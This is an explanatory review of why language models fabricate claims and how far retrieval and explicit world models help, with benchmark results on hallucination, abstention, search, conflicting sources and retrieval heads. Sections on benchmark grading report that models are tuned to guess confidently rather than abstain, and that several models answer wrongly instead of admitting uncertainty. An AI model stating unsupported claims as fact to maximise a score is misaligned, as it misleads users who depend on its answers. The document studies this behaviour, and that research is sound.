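# Whether retrieval and explicit world models make language model claims reliable

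## What a reliable claim is and why language models fabricate

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models, and people use them to look up facts, summarise documents and draft legal or medical text. Their output is fluent whether or not it is true, so readers cannot judge its accuracy by its fluency. To reduce false claims, engineers commonly give the model documents to read before it answers, or attach an explicit model of how some part of the world works, from which the system can compute an answer. How much either method helps depends on what "reliable" means and why language models produce falsehoods.

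### One question, four answers

Suppose someone asks a model who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The winner was Jon Fosse. (The question, and the wrong answer below, come from Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, a position paper discussed further on.)

| Text in front of the model | Answer | True? | Does the text support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official announcement, which names Fosse | Jon Fosse | Yes | Yes |
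| An article on the ceremony that names no winner | Jon Fosse | Yes | No |
| A spoof news page that names Haruki Murakami | Haruki Murakami | No | Yes |
| The article that names no winner | Haruki Murakami | No | No |

*Factuality* is whether a claim is true of the world. *Groundedness* is whether the claim's intended source supports it, regardless of whether the claim is true. The distinction matters for the spoof page, where the answer is fully grounded but wrong, so comparing it with its source would not expose the mistake. The true but unsupported answer is harder to judge, because it would satisfy a person who only wants the name but would be a fault in a summary of the article.

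The last row is a *fabrication*, a claim stated as fact without support from the model's training data or the preceding text (assuming that no training text named Murakami as the winner). Fabrications are usually false but can be true by chance. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday will be right about once in 365 tries. *Abstention* means declining to answer or saying that it does not know, which the model could have done here. People who rely on a system need its assertions to be true and supported by any sources it cites, and they need it to abstain when it can't meet those conditions.

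### How a model produces a sentence

Software splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. In the first stage of training, pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of stored numbers, to make the tokens that actually come next in a huge body of text more probable. This objective does not label sentences as true or false. A second stage, post-training, turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions. The model's *parametric knowledge* is what its weights retain about the world, and its *context* is the text it receives when answering. A model that answers without retrieval or other tools answers *closed-book*.

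Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, called its *activations*, which the next layer transforms. *Attention heads* move information between positions. Each head computes how much weight to give each earlier token and copies information from those with the most weight, which is how a name in a retrieved passage can reach the answer. *Feed-forward layers* work on one position at a time, and researchers often attribute the recall of stored facts at least partly to them.

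Researchers use two tools to study these internals. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that point in the network, but the network may not use it. In an *activation intervention*, researchers change activations during a run and observe how the output changes. If the answer shifts as they would expect from the change in the property, they have evidence that the network uses the information.

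### Why pretraining leads to false statements

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a careful statistical account of fabrication. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that pretraining would push a model towards errors like this even if every sentence in the training data were true.

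The proof ties writing valid text to an easier task, recognising it. Divide all plausible texts into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E. The Is-It-Valid task asks which group a given text belongs to. Half the test items come from the distribution of the training text, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier here: call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and call it an error if not. Then

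error rate in generation ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The classifier can fail by passing an error as valid. This happens only when the model gives the error a probability above 1/|E|, so the model also generates that error at least that often. The classifier can also fail by rejecting valid text. If the texts it rejects make up 30% of real text, then about 30% of a calibrated model's output consists of texts that the model rates as individually improbable. Valid texts can account for very little of that 30%, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E| and errors vastly outnumber valid texts. The rest must be errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid texts and errors each make up half the test.

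The term δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the share of real text and the share of the model's own output that fall above the threshold. Pretraining tends to close this gap, because while it exists, scaling the probabilities of the texts above the threshold up or down would reduce the model's training loss. A badly calibrated system can escape the bound. For example, a system that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that combines a fixed database of questions and answers with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and colleagues conclude that errors are inevitable only for base models, which are the direct output of pretraining.

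Birthdays are the bad case because no pattern predicts them. For a birthday missing from the training data, a classifier can do little better than chance, and the bound on errors approaches its maximum. To estimate how much is missing, the paper uses a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of items that occur exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be one that has not occurred at all. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training text, while the birthday of someone mentioned only in an obituary may appear once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The errors need not be on the facts that appear once, since the number of those facts is used only to estimate how many similar facts are missing from the data.

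In the exact statement, the error rate is, with 99% probability, at least the once-seen share minus three corrections: 2/|E|, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N and δ. Here N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the number of wrong answers per question. For birthdays (364 wrong dates) and 100 million examples, the first two corrections total about two percentage points, so the 20% becomes 18% before δ is subtracted. The result holds in a simplified setting where the facts are random, independent of one another and always written in the same way. Real facts often break these assumptions, and the theorem gives no error rate for any actual chatbot.

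Some errors are not caused by missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, not as separate letters it can count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and reached the correct answer, 1. Kalai and colleagues classify this error as a poor fit between model and task, and retrieving a document would not have prevented it.

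### Why the guessing survives later training

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that it has not done so because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so tuning a model for high scores teaches it to guess. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined graded this way.

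*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed successor to that paper, illustrates the effect with two OpenAI models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

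The proposed fix is to penalize errors and state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points, where t is a threshold chosen by the examiner. A model that is right with probability p can expect p − (1−p) × t/(1−t) points from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2, but its own formula and the 2026 version both give 3.) A model with 80% confidence should then answer, because it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, while a model with 70% confidence should abstain, because it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points from answering. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. At t = 0 there is no penalty, so the score is ordinary accuracy.

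Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. When only accuracy counted, the safeguard cut errors but lowered every model's score, so a developer who watched only that number would drop it. When the instructions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty. Without the safeguard, the models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

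The experiment is good evidence that models are overconfident and that the scoring system discourages one particular cure. It is weaker evidence for the larger claim that fabrication persists because of how benchmarks are graded, since it did not include retraining a model under different grading. That claim rests on the plausible premise that developers optimise for what leaderboards reward. Three of the four authors did the work at OpenAI, so they are well placed to know whether developers do this.

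Kalai and colleagues grant that a number of studies found fewer fabrications when models could retrieve documents, but they argue that search does not remove the incentive to guess. Their argument about grading applies to any language model, including one with a search engine, because binary grading still makes a guess worth more than an abstention whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer. Search also may not help with errors such as miscounted letters. In the 2026 version, they add that some questions, such as those about unlisted birthdays, will stay unanswerable however good search becomes.

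### Hallucination as a wrong model of the world

Liu and colleagues object that this overemphasizes confidence. They give the example of an agent, a model that acts on a web page, whose representation of the page is missing a "Submit" button that is there. If the agent is well calibrated, it will report that it is unsure how to proceed. It will have made no false claim, but the payment still won't go through.

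Around 2019, machine translation researchers used "hallucination" to mean output unrelated to the source sentence. In summarisation, the word came to cover anything the document did not support, including true statements. As models became more capable, it increasingly came to mean a false statement. Suppose a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, a user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might count that reply as a hallucination, while a researcher who works on open questions might not.

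Under the proposed definition, whoever runs a test must specify a reference world, a view and a conflict policy. The reference world is what claims are checked against, such as a document, a database, the rules and current position of a chess game, or the state of a web page. The view is the part of that world the model can see. The conflict policy determines which source takes precedence when sources disagree. Each claim in an output is then true, false or unknown, and the output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. The Murakami answer taken from the spoof page is a hallucination if the policy ranks the real world above the document, but not if it ranks the document first.

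The framework is mostly useful for diagnosis. In its terms, retrieval enlarges the model's view. This should help a great deal when the reference world consists of separate facts that someone has written down, as the paper accepts. Even with perfect retrieval, though, a model can misread a passage or wrongly resolve a conflict between the passage and its memory. Retrieval also supplies nothing when the answer has to be worked out, as with whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled. For the same reason, Liu and colleagues expect retrieval to help little with running code or navigating web pages. These points are argued from the framework rather than measured, but the framework lends itself to measurement because software can check each claim against the known state of a chess game or simulated database without a human judge.

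The paper describes hallucination as inaccurate *internal* world modelling, but its formal test uses only the model's output. A model therefore fails the test even if it holds the right information internally but states a falsehood because its training rewarded confident answers. Elsewhere the paper distinguishes such "incentive errors" from hallucination, but no one could separate the two without looking inside the network. The test also doesn't count a claim as a hallucination if the verdict is "unknown". This excludes clear fabrications, such as one of the paper's examples, in which a model says the fictional country of Freedonia has a population of two million.

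### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, runs a benchmark on this point, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains. The net score counts right answers minus wrong ones on a scale from −100 to 100, with no penalty for abstaining, which matches the rule above at t = 0.5. The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", a name that is easy to misread. It is the share of responses other than correct ones that were wrong answers, so it measures how often a model answers wrongly when it lacks the right answer. At the launch in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, and hallucination rates of 64% and 81% respectively.

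By September 2026 the best accuracy on the older question set had reached 67%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page of that month. A revised version in October removed the saturated questions. It has 3,000 questions and allows no tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so the results are closed-book. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. The other figures below are calculated from these and given as rounded percentages of all questions.

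| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Net score | Score if an error cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 45 |

Fable 5.1 would rank well ahead on an accuracy leaderboard, but it gave a wrong answer to about two thirds of the questions it did not get right. That share is within the range of the accuracy leaders a year earlier, though the comparison is loose because the question set was different. Carbon's accuracy is nine points lower than Fable 5.1's, but it makes less than a quarter as many errors. The last column is hypothetical, since a model might abstain more if its instructions stated the larger penalty for errors, but it shows how much a ranking depends on the size of that penalty.

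A low hallucination rate by itself proves little, because a model can get one by abstaining whenever it doesn't know the answer, even if it rarely knows. The lowest rate on the current page is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. On the older question set, the lowest was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

### Evidence to read, or a model to compute with

*Retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, fetches documents relevant to a question and places them in the context before the model answers. It can supply facts, such as a person's birthday, that appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to learn. Its success depends on whether the right document exists, whether that document is accurate, and whether the model uses it instead of what it has memorised.

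Other questions have answers that aren't written down anywhere, such as where the pieces are after twenty moves of a new game, or what would happen to a shop's sales if it doubled its prices. To answer them, engineers can give the language model a component that explicitly represents the state of the domain, or its causes and effects, and computes the result. The language model then has to translate the question correctly into a form the component can use and report the result accurately. Errors can occur at either step, or because the component represents the world inaccurately.

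Even if retrieval or an explicit world model made a system's claims reliable, that would not settle whether the system understands them. The database with a calculator attached never fabricates, but hardly anyone would say it understands chemistry because it can return the symbol for gold. Conversely, Liu and colleagues point out that a model could track a chessboard accurately in its internal state and still make overconfident statements when it is given only part of the game. Researchers therefore test for understanding separately, by examining models' behaviour and internal workings, and they disagree about what passing such a test would prove.

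## How retrieval supplies evidence and where it falls short

Getting the right text to the model takes several steps, and the answer can go missing at any of them.

### From a collection of documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, software splits the collection into passages, since whole documents would soon fill the context. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) split Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that named RAG. Splitting can separate a passage from information needed to understand it. For example, a passage that begins "He won the prize the following year" is of little use if the name and the year are in the previous passage.

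Next, a neural network called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Another encoder turns the question into a vector of the same length. Training adjusts the encoders so that a question and the passages that answer it get similar vectors. The system measures similarity with the inner product, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. If the question's vector is (1, 2), a passage at (2, 1) scores 1×2 + 2×1 = 4 and a passage at (0, 1) scores 2. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, and an index finds the highest scores approximately, without checking every passage.

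Vectors can match a question to a passage that shares none of its words. Lewis and colleagues compared vector retrieval with BM25, a standard method that scores passages by the words they share with the query. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, their system got 44.0% right with vectors and 31.8% with BM25. On FEVER, where the task is to check claims against Wikipedia, BM25 was slightly better, perhaps because the claims are full of names.

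Many systems then *rerank* the best-scoring passages. The encoders process the question and the passage separately, so they can miss how the two relate. A reranker processes the question together with one passage and gives the pair a relevance score. This is too slow for millions of passages but practical for a few dozen. Reranking isn't always needed. Lewis and colleagues' system had no reranker but scored 44.5% on the Natural Questions test set, compared with 41.5% for an earlier system that had one.

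Finally, software places the top passages in the context with the question, and the model generates an answer.

### The formula

Lewis and colleagues described the whole process as one probability:

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) p(y|x,z)

In this formula, x is the question, y is an answer and z is a passage. The term p(z|x) is the weight that the retriever gives to passage z. The system computes it by raising e to the power of each passage's score and dividing by the total, so that the weights add up to 1. The term p(y|x,z) is the probability that the language model produces answer y given the question and that one passage. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The sum Σ_z in principle covers every passage in the collection, but the system uses only the top few (five or ten during training).

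Suppose a system is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and retrieves two passages. The official announcement scores 4 and a spoof page that names Murakami scores 2, which gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the model answers "Jon Fosse" with probability 0.95 after reading the announcement and 0.05 after reading the spoof, the total probability of that answer is 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.12 × 0.05 = 0.84. If the scores were swapped, it would drop to 0.16, even though the system still retrieves the announcement. The retriever's weight depends on how well a passage matches the question, and neither that weight nor the model's answer probability measures whether the passage is true.

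Lewis and colleagues trained the question encoder and the language model together to make correct answers more probable, without labels showing which passage was the right one. The retriever had already been trained to find passages that contain answers. The resulting model was more accurate than T5-11B, a far larger closed-book model that scored 34.5% on Natural Questions. It also answered 11.8% of those questions correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer, so it was still using its parametric knowledge.

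*SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard pipeline, in which the model receives all the top passages at once. The passages have no separate weights, so how much each one counts depends on how the model processes the context.

### Search agents

A fixed pipeline searches once, using the words the user typed. If someone asks who was prime minister of Norway when the 2023 Nobel laureate in literature was born, a single search is likely to fail because probably no passage connects those facts. A search agent can find that the laureate was Jon Fosse, search for his year of birth, and then search for the prime minister in that year.

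Mishra and colleagues describe this as a loop. At each step the model has a working memory containing the question, its earlier queries and reasoning, and the retrieved text. It uses this memory to choose its next action, which may be a new search, a step of reasoning, a call to another tool or a decision to stop and answer. The loop lets the model recover from a bad first search, but mistakes can also spread, because a wrong name picked up in one step goes into the query for the next.

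### The fact is missing, or the search misses it

News is a good test of retrieval, because a model cannot have memorised events that happened after its training. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study from Stanford University and the company Together AI, tested six chatbots on same-day news for 14 days in February 2026. Each day the researchers collected articles from six regional BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 five-option questions a day for each service, 2,100 in all, and the chatbots answered them using their own search tools.

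Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions, so its lead means little. Switching search off lowered the chatbots' scores on the US and Canada questions by 31 to 46 percentage points. They still got 51–61% right, far above the 20% expected from guessing, because a model with knowledge of the people and the background can often infer the most likely option. The options also helped the chatbots that could search, whose accuracy fell from 87% to about 71% in a one-day check when they had to answer in their own words.

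Three language models then sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. In 39% of them, the search returned nothing relevant enough, and in 33% it found a different source on the same topic with different details. The chatbot had the right source and misread it in only 3%. All three models agreed on just over half the errors, so the shares are approximate, but retrieval problems outnumber misreadings by so much that relabelling some cases would not change the order. Retrieval also depends on the chatbot, which writes the queries and picks among the results.

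Sometimes a chatbot cannot retrieve the original source. The BBC restricts AI companies from collecting its pages, and three of the six chatbots cited it in at most 0.2% of their answers. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited it but still got 90% of its answers right, so other outlets usually carried the same facts.

The chatbots were less accurate on the Hindi questions, averaging 79%, against 89–91% for the other languages. One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC Hindi article said 7%, but the search returned English-language sources that said 10–12%, and chatbots answered from those. Such an answer is grounded in its source and may be true, but the test marks it wrong because it uses the BBC article as the answer key. Suzgun and colleagues attribute most of the Hindi gap to search tools that favour English pages. They also note that they sent every query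 from servers in the United States, which may have made English results more likely, and that the Hindi articles covered more local topics.

### On topic, but not enough

A passage can be relevant to a question without giving enough information to answer it. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context *sufficient* if the information in it supports a plausible answer to the question. If the question is which country Ali lives in, a text that says only that he lives in Paris is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that he took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend.

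A system can apply this definition while it is running because doing so doesn't require knowing the right answer. Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro label contexts as sufficient or not, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. The definition doesn't require the context to be true, so the spoof page that names Murakami is sufficient context for the Nobel question.

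The study used the labels to examine several 2024 models on three sets of questions. Insufficient context was common. In MuSiQue, whose questions require combining two to four facts, the context was insufficient for 55.4% of the sampled questions, even though the dataset comes with its own passages. Leading models still answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In other cases the model could give the answer without the passages, or could supply the one fact they left out.

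When the models could not answer correctly, they tended to give a wrong answer rather than abstain. Adding documents made abstention rarer overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% of questions to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Overall accuracy improved, but some of the new answers were wrong. Joren and colleagues suspect that any text in the context, relevant or not, makes a model more confident. The models also made mistakes when the context contained enough information to answer, for instance by failing to combine two facts in it.

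Making the system abstain whenever the context is insufficient would discard the 35–62% of answers that were right. Joren and colleagues instead trained a small statistical model to predict errors from the sufficiency label and the language model's own confidence. The system abstains when the predicted risk is too high. Among the questions the system answered, this raised accuracy by 2–10%, depending on the language model, the questions and how often the system was allowed to abstain.

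### Sources that conflict

*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains questions for which a Google search brings up conflicting or useless results. Seal-Hard has 254 of them. Its hardest 111 form Seal-0, which contains only questions that a group of models, including GPT-4.1, failed in all 10–15 attempts. With search, GPT-5 scored 43.2% on Seal-0 and 63.8% on Seal-Hard. These scores are a poor measure of how often search fails on ordinary questions, because the benchmark's questions were chosen for their difficulty. They are more useful for comparing one condition with another.

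Search raised GPT-5's score on Seal-Hard by 26 points, from 37.8%. (Pham and colleagues tested GPT-5 after publishing the questions, so the model may have had access to the answers.) DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 22.4% without search to 11.0% with it, although another table in the paper shows a smaller fall, from 19.3% to 15.4%. GPT-5 used ChatGPT's built-in search, while DeepSeek-R1 had Google results pasted into its prompt. GPT-4.1, which Pham and colleagues tested both ways, rose from 15.0% to 20.5% with the built-in search and fell to 14.6% with pasted results. Models can apparently be trained to read search results well.

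Conflicting results did less harm than useless ones. The reasoning model o3 got 34.7% right when the expected results mixed correct and misleading answers, and 30.0% when none of them contained the answer.

Models often answered incorrectly even when Pham and colleagues gave them only the document with the answer. GPT-4.1 got 48.0% right and o3-mini 56.7%. Misreadings were rare in the news study, but its questions asked for a single detail from an article, while most SealQA questions require several steps of reasoning, counting, or reading a chart or table. These questions are hard for people too. Five researchers with 15 minutes per question and free use of Google averaged 38.8% on a sample of 50. They averaged 50.4% after receiving five pages, one of which contained the answer.

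Retrieving more passages can make a model's answers worse, even when the right passage is among them. In another test, Pham and colleagues mixed the document containing the answer with distractors, which looked relevant but didn't help. With the right document placed first, GPT-4o mini scored 24.0% with 12 distractors and 3.9% with 30, while GPT-4.1 mini fell only from 32.7% to 29.5%. Earlier models had tended to overlook evidence in the middle of a long context, but the researchers found no clear sign of this. The models had trouble identifying the useful document wherever it appeared.

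### Sources that are out of date or false

Lewis and colleagues measured the effect of an outdated collection. They asked their system who held 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, using Wikipedia from each date. With the matching edition, the system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. It named only 4% of the 2018 leaders with the 2016 edition, and 12% of the 2016 leaders with the 2018 edition. Replacing the documents therefore updates the system without retraining, but until that happens it is wrong about nearly everything that has changed.

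Most facts don't change quickly. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) reports that six models averaged 71.4% on general questions with Wikipedia from 2025 and 71.1% with Wikipedia from 2018. For facts that do change, even live search may not solve the problem. On Seal-Hard, o3 with web search correctly answered 39.2% of questions with permanent answers, but only 17.2% of those whose answers typically change within a year.

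False sources are harder to deal with because some people write them to be found. NPR's *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* describes an August 2026 experiment on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. NPR, an American broadcaster, and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, put 30 questions to chatbots and search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All the chatbots pointed out the mistake.

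Chatbots debunked the false story about three quarters of the time over the 30 questions. NPR counted a failure when a chatbot repeated the story or did not challenge it at all. For ordinary search, it counted a failure when the relevant links on the first page offered only false information. By these measures, chatbots failed less often than search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the ordinary results did. Google's summaries debunked the story in most cases, while Microsoft Bing's usually did not.

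If anything, the comparison favors the search engines, since one accurate link was enough for a pass even if a user might never click on it. The chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as those sites appeared among the search links, which suggests that their advantage came from how they used their sources rather than from finding more reliable ones. But thirty questions in English is a small sample, and Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" answers included useful context and links.

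Suzgun and colleagues got much worse results with their own false premises. For each question, they changed one detail of a real BBC story and presented the altered detail as true. One article, for example, quoted a figure of 53% from the Center for Progressive Reform, and the question attributed it to the Heritage Foundation. One answer option was that there was not enough information. The four chatbots in this test had scored 88–96% on the standard questions. On the altered ones, Grok 4 scored 70%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 46% and GPT-5 19%, which is close to guessing among six options. Claude flagged 78% of the false premises but often still picked a wrong option.

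The two experiments used different scoring and different chatbot versions, and they probably also differed in what a search could find. NewsGuard already had fact-checks of the stories in its test, and other outlets may have published corrections. Suzgun and colleagues had just made up their errors, so nobody had published corrections of them, and a chatbot could catch one only by checking the question against the original facts.

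### Questions that no document can answer

Xie and colleagues also tested how search affects abstention. They assembled 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable ones ask about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some assume something false ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and some leave out necessary information ("What is the capital of Georgia?", where Georgia could be the country or the US state). A model counts as abstaining on these questions if it points out the problem or asks for clarification.

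They tested nine models with and without a tool for searching Wikipedia. Average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8% with search. Abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. (The paper describes these as a gain of 24.0% and a loss of 12.8%, which are relative changes.)

Much of that loss comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight models fell from 52.7% to 50.2%. On this evidence, searching Wikipedia barely reduces abstention in larger models. Live web search lowered it more. Xie and colleagues tested live search with six of those eight models, which abstained 46.5% of the time on average, compared with 52.5% without search.

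When o4-mini could search up to 19 times, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches, but its abstention rate kept falling. GPT-4o mini also became less likely to abstain on an unanswerable question after a run of answerable ones in the same conversation.

Xie and colleagues suggest that part of the cause is that people mostly write down what is known, and seldom write that something is unknown or that a question makes no sense. Only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions gave any such sign. Models abstained 89–99% of the time when all the retrieved documents gave one, and 16–20% of the time when all of them seemed to support an answer. This comparison groups questions by what the search happened to find, so part of the difference may be that some questions are more obviously unanswerable. Adding ten artificial documents for each question,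 all stating that the question was unanswerable, raised abstention only from 50.2% to 53.8%, perhaps because the search often ranked these documents too low.

Instructions worked better. Putting examples of good abstentions in the prompt raised the abstention rate to 63.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.6%. The models still tried to answer more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

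### An error budget

A made-up example shows how these failures add up. Suppose the retrieved text is sufficient for 80 questions out of 100, and the model gets 95% of those right and the rest wrong. Of the other 20, it gets 40% right (within the range that Joren and colleagues found), gets 45% wrong, and abstains on 15%.

| Retrieved text | Questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
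| Sufficient | 80 | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Insufficient | 20 | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 84 | 13 | 3 |

Nine of the 13 errors come from the 20% of questions with insufficient text. The next table compares some possible improvements using the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, which deducts either one or three points for each error.

| Change | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
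|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 13 | 3 | 71 | 45 |
| Halve the errors made with sufficient text | 86 | 11 | 3 | 75 | 53 |
| Halve the number of questions with insufficient text | 89.5 | 9 | 1.5 | 80.5 | 62.5 |
| Turn half the errors made with insufficient text into abstentions | 84 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 75.5 | 58.5 |
| Always abstain when the text is insufficient | 76 | 4 | 20 | 72 | 64 |

Better retrieval adds the most correct answers and gives the best score when each error subtracts one point. When the text retrieved for a question goes from insufficient to sufficient, the chance of a correct answer rises from 40% to 95% and the chance of an error falls from 45% to 5%. Better reading helps less because the model already reads well in this example. Reading would matter much more with questions as hard as SealQA's.

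When the penalty for an error is three points, always abstaining on insufficient text scores slightly higher than better retrieval, assuming the system can tell perfectly when the text is insufficient. If it judged correctly 93% of the time, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did on the 115 test examples, and its mistakes were spread evenly, it would also abstain on some questions it could have answered. Its score would drop from 64 to about 58, below that of better retrieval. Abstaining would then score higher only if the penalty were about four points or more, as it might be for a medical or legal question.

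## How a model weighs retrieved text against what it has memorised

Researchers call a contradiction between retrieved text and what a model has memorised a *knowledge conflict*. Either source can be right. Burundi moved its political capital from Bujumbura to Gitega in 2019, so a model trained mostly on older text may still have Bujumbura in its weights, and a current article would be correct. If a page claimed that the capital of France is Rome, the weights would be correct. Since 2024, researchers have traced how a network arrives at one answer or the other and found several ways to make it favour the passage or its memory, but they disagree about which it should favour.

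### Heads that copy from the context

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the attention heads that carry information from a long text into the answer. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in an unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle could answer. One needle recommended a sandwich in Dolores Park, on a sunny day, as San Francisco's best activity. A head copies a token if the token it gives most weight to is in the needle and is also the one the model is writing. The head's score is

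retrieval score = (needle tokens the head copies) / (all tokens in the needle)

Wu and colleagues scored each attention head by the fraction of a "needle", a short passage planted in a long text, that it copied. A head that copied 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scored 0.9. They averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model and called a head a *retrieval head* if its average reached 0.1. In models from four families, only about 3–6% of heads did.

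When they then disabled the 50 strongest retrieval heads, every model scored below 50% on the needle test. Disabling random heads did much less damage. One model with its retrieval heads disabled recommended going to the beach, a fluent answer with no basis in the text. Disabling retrieval heads also made Mistral-7B worse at answering questions about recent news articles. It made little difference when Mistral-7B answered general-knowledge questions directly, which suggests that those answers came from its weights. It did more harm when the model wrote out its reasoning first, because the model had to refer back to the question and its own earlier steps.

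Intact models sometimes failed too. When a model picked the wrong part of the text, its retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong place. When it made something up, they mostly attended to the first token of the input, which carries little information.

The retrieval score counts only word-for-word copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that it may miss heads that help a model paraphrase a passage or reason about it. The score is still in use. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes it and tries to improve models by optimising their retrieval heads.

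### Where the two answers meet

The planted fact in a needle-in-a-haystack test does not compete with anything the model has memorised. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested text that contradicts the model's memory. They kept only countries whose capitals a model could already name, and put a false statement before each question, such as that the capital of France is Rome. Then they disabled parts of two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and recorded how the probability of the answer changed.

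In GPT-2 XL, the answer formed in three stages. Early feed-forward layers added related information to the activations at words such as "France". Attention heads then carried the question to the last token, where the model predicts its answer. In later layers, other heads brought the competing answers to that token. *Context heads* copied "Rome" from the passage, and *memory heads* extracted "Paris" from the activations at "France".

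When the model was going to answer Paris, blocking attention to "Rome" made Paris more likely, as expected. Blocking attention to "France" in the false sentence made Paris less likely, so the sentence was helping the model recall the fact it contradicted.

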